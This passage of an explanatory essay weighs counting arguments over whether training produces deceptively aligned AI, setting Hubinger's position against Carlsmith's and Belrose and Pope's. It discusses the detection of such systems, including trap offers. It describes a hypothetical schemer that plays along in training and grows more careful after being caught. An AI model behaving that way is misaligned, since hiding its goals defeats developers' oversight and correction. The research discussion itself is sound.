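Hubinger compares three kinds of system, all of which understand perfectly what the designers want and act accordingly in training:

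- An *internally aligned* system has the intended goal itself.
- A *corrigibly aligned* system has the goal of finding out what the designers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned system has some other long-term goal and plays along for now.

Because they behave identically in training, the first premise is true by construction.

He first counts the possible systems of each kind. There is essentially one way to have exactly the intended goal and several ways to point to what the designers want, but a deceptive system can have almost any long-term goal. He then compares the simplest system of each kind, assuming that all three need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so that only their goals differ in length. A full description of the designers' wishes gets longer as those wishes become more complicated, while a deceptive system's goal can still be something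 as short as "gold coins, for ever".

Deception does require extra computation, since the system has to work out each time that it should cooperate. A bias towards fast algorithms would make it less likely. Hubinger doubts that this will help much, because the smallest network that can just fit the data tends to generalise poorly, so developers have reason to avoid selecting it. He also says nobody knows how large deception's advantage is, and that it could be ten bits or 10,000.

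Carlsmith thinks the simplicity advantage of deceptive goals may be tiny. Any system that is good enough at its job already has concepts such as honesty and reward, so its goal only has to point to one of them. If it has $2^{50}$ concepts, an average pointer needs at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the simplest deceptive goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

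But a small share of the parameters can still make a large difference to volume. In the ten-bit genome, each additional required bit halved a phenotype's frequency. If the same is true here, a goal that needs 50 fewer bits is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times as likely, and even Hubinger's ten bits would make a goal about 1,000 times as likely. We can't call the difference in parameters negligible without knowing how much it changes the volume.

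The conversion applies equally to anything extra that deception requires. Carlsmith suggests that reasoning about why to play along, and when to stop, may take additional parameters. If these add 60 bits, they outweigh a saving of 50. Hubinger would answer that the system does this reasoning while it runs, using planning abilities it needs anyway, so the reasoning takes time but doesn't lengthen the system's description. Who is right depends on how future networks plan, and neither offers a measurement.

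If training selects strongly for simplicity, and "maximise hydrogen" happens to be the simplest long-term goal, we should expect training to produce systems with that goal, even if the training is entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, and most stories about deceptive AI involve goals more closely related to training. One could reply that whatever matters in training becomes simpler for the network to aim at, but that would make the intended goal simpler too.

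### The same count applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope argue that this way of counting would also wrongly predict that training nearly always produces networks that fail on new data. A network that generalises has to give particular outputs on new inputs, whereas one that only memorises its training data can give any outputs on them, so there are far more ways to memorise.

They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit all the examples. Networks trained on this problem generalise, even though the share of these functions that also give the right answer to more than half of the other questions is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate.

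Belrose and Pope say the mistake is the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice only because people make them to land on each face equally often. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Hubinger replies that one should count weights or programs, not functions. Consider all the one-megabyte (8-million-bit) files that contain a program which fits the training data. Suppose a program that memorises the data needs half the file. The other 4 million bits are free, which allows $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ such files. A program that actually adds might need only 8,000 bits, which leaves 7,992,000 free and allows $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ files. The files that generalise then outnumber those that memorise by a factor of $2^{3{,}992{,}000}$,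 for the same reason that phenotypes with few constrained sites are common.

This answers the parody, since counting now gives the right result for overfitting. It doesn't by itself support the argument about deception, which now has to count weight settings too. Hubinger's "essentially one" internally aligned system corresponds to a vast number of weight settings, just as there are many files that add. Steven Byrnes, another participant in the discussion, offers a way to do the count. He points out that a program that takes its goal from whatever random bits are in memory is very short, because it doesn't have to specify the goal. Critics replied that programs are the wrong model, since gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose structure and size are fixed.

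The choice of what to count matters even in much simpler cases. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. This probability is undefined until we specify how to pick the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle.

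For a neural network, the distribution of initial weights does specify this, so its prior over functions is well defined. But training changes how likely each function is. The 2026 post gives an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny share would give it legs, yet evolution readily produced intelligent animals with legs. A count over all possible weights could be just as misleading about what a particular training process finds.

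Belrose and Pope have a second objection, which would apply even with a better count. The argument assumes that a goal is a separate part, a "slot" that could hold any goal while the rest of the system stays the same. They expect networks to learn many habits suited to particular situations instead, because maintaining a planner general enough to serve any goal takes a lot of resources. We might then describe the habits as a goal, but we would be inferring that goal from the behaviour, and there would be no slot whose possible contents we could count.

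Deception looks less simple if we count behaviours instead. A deceptive system must behave well for as long as it might be in training, then change sharply in response to subtle signs that it isn't. Belrose and Pope note that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A defender can reply that a schemer has the same goal throughout, and only the best way to pursue it changes. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first treats behaviour as the output and the second treats the goal as the output, so a bias measured for one may not hold for the other. Applying results about random networks here is also risky, because a trained language model already has to change its answer when someone adds "not".

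### What each side needs to be true

A toy calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose a network does have a goal slot and its weights fill the slot at random. Let $g$ be the share of settings that give the intended goal, $G$ the share that give a goal worth deceiving people for, and $m$ the number of extra bits that deception needs elsewhere in the network. If each required bit halves the volume, the volumes of the two kinds of system are in the ratio

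$$\frac{V_{\text{deceptive}}}{V_{\text{intended}}}=\frac{G}{g}\times2^{-m}.$$

If a slot has 20 bits, with one setting for the intended goal and half of all settings suitable for deception, then $G/g$ is $2^{19}$, or 524,288. Deceptive systems then have 512 times as much volume as intended ones if deception needs ten extra bits, but intended systems have 2,048 times as much volume as deceptive ones if it needs 30.

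| Position | What has to be true of the volumes |
|---|---|
| Hubinger: training favours deception | $G/g$ is large and $m$ is small |
| Carlsmith: the advantage from simpler goals may be tiny | Fixing a few dozen more parameters costs little volume, or $m$ cancels the saving |
| Belrose and Pope: scheming is very unlikely | Deceptive behaviour has very little volume, with or without a goal slot |

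Nobody has measured $G$, $g$ or $m$, or the volume of any goal that would lead a system to deceive its developers. Such a measurement would need a test that detects deception even in systems trying to hide it, and behaviour in training can't provide one. A more realistic start would be to compare the volumes of "go right" and "get the coin" in networks small enough to sample thoroughly. This would test the second and third premises for a real pair of goals but provide no information about $m$.

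All this assumes that volume decides the outcome. Hubinger also considers the case where the path of training matters more. He supposes that early in training a system learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as a faulty way of recognising gold coins, and also learns how its training works. Gradient descent could then correct the substitutes one by one, or it could turn them into long-term goals. He argues that the second change is much shorter, because a system with long-term goals will work out for itself that it should do exactly what training rewards. His argument doesn't require simple goals to have more volume, but it does require each step to improve performance.

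### Fit, volume and rarity

When training rewards two goals differently, fit to the training signal can outweigh a large difference in volume, as it did in CoinRun once the coin moved. Developers can create such cases on purpose. Suppose the designers want an agent to collect gold coins only in the current episode, but it has learned to want them for ever. Carlsmith suggests offering the agent a trade in which it gives up coins in this episode for more later, and training it to refuse.

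This works only until the system understands that it is in training. After that, a schemer might refuse the offer because accepting would expose it. Hubinger has a similar worry that training a deceptive system after it falls for a trap may not make it honest, but just more careful about when to act. He thinks becoming more careful is the smaller change.

If the training signal no longer separates the goals, more training of the same kind doesn't change a Bayesian learner's odds between them. Developers would have to change the odds another way, such as through the architecture or the pretraining data. They could also look inside the network for a difference that doesn't show in its behaviour. By Hubinger's measure, ten bits would be manageable, but 10,000 might require a fundamentally different way of training.

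A goal can also fit the training reward perfectly and never appear, because reinforcement learning can't reward behaviour that the system never tries. This could protect against scheming, but it could also rule out the intended goal if that goal requires behaviour the system never tries.

Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent can easily get from an ordinary short-term goal to scheming, because it makes only small changes. Making a system care about a slightly longer period may bring no extra reward if the system still can't avoid being modified within that period. He compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny adjustment to the man's brain would make him care above all about the distant future.

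But Carlsmith doesn't rule it out, because people have also wrongly thought that small improvements could never produce an eye. Whether small improvements could produce scheming depends on whether a system that plans slightly beyond the end of an episode already earns more reward than one that doesn't.
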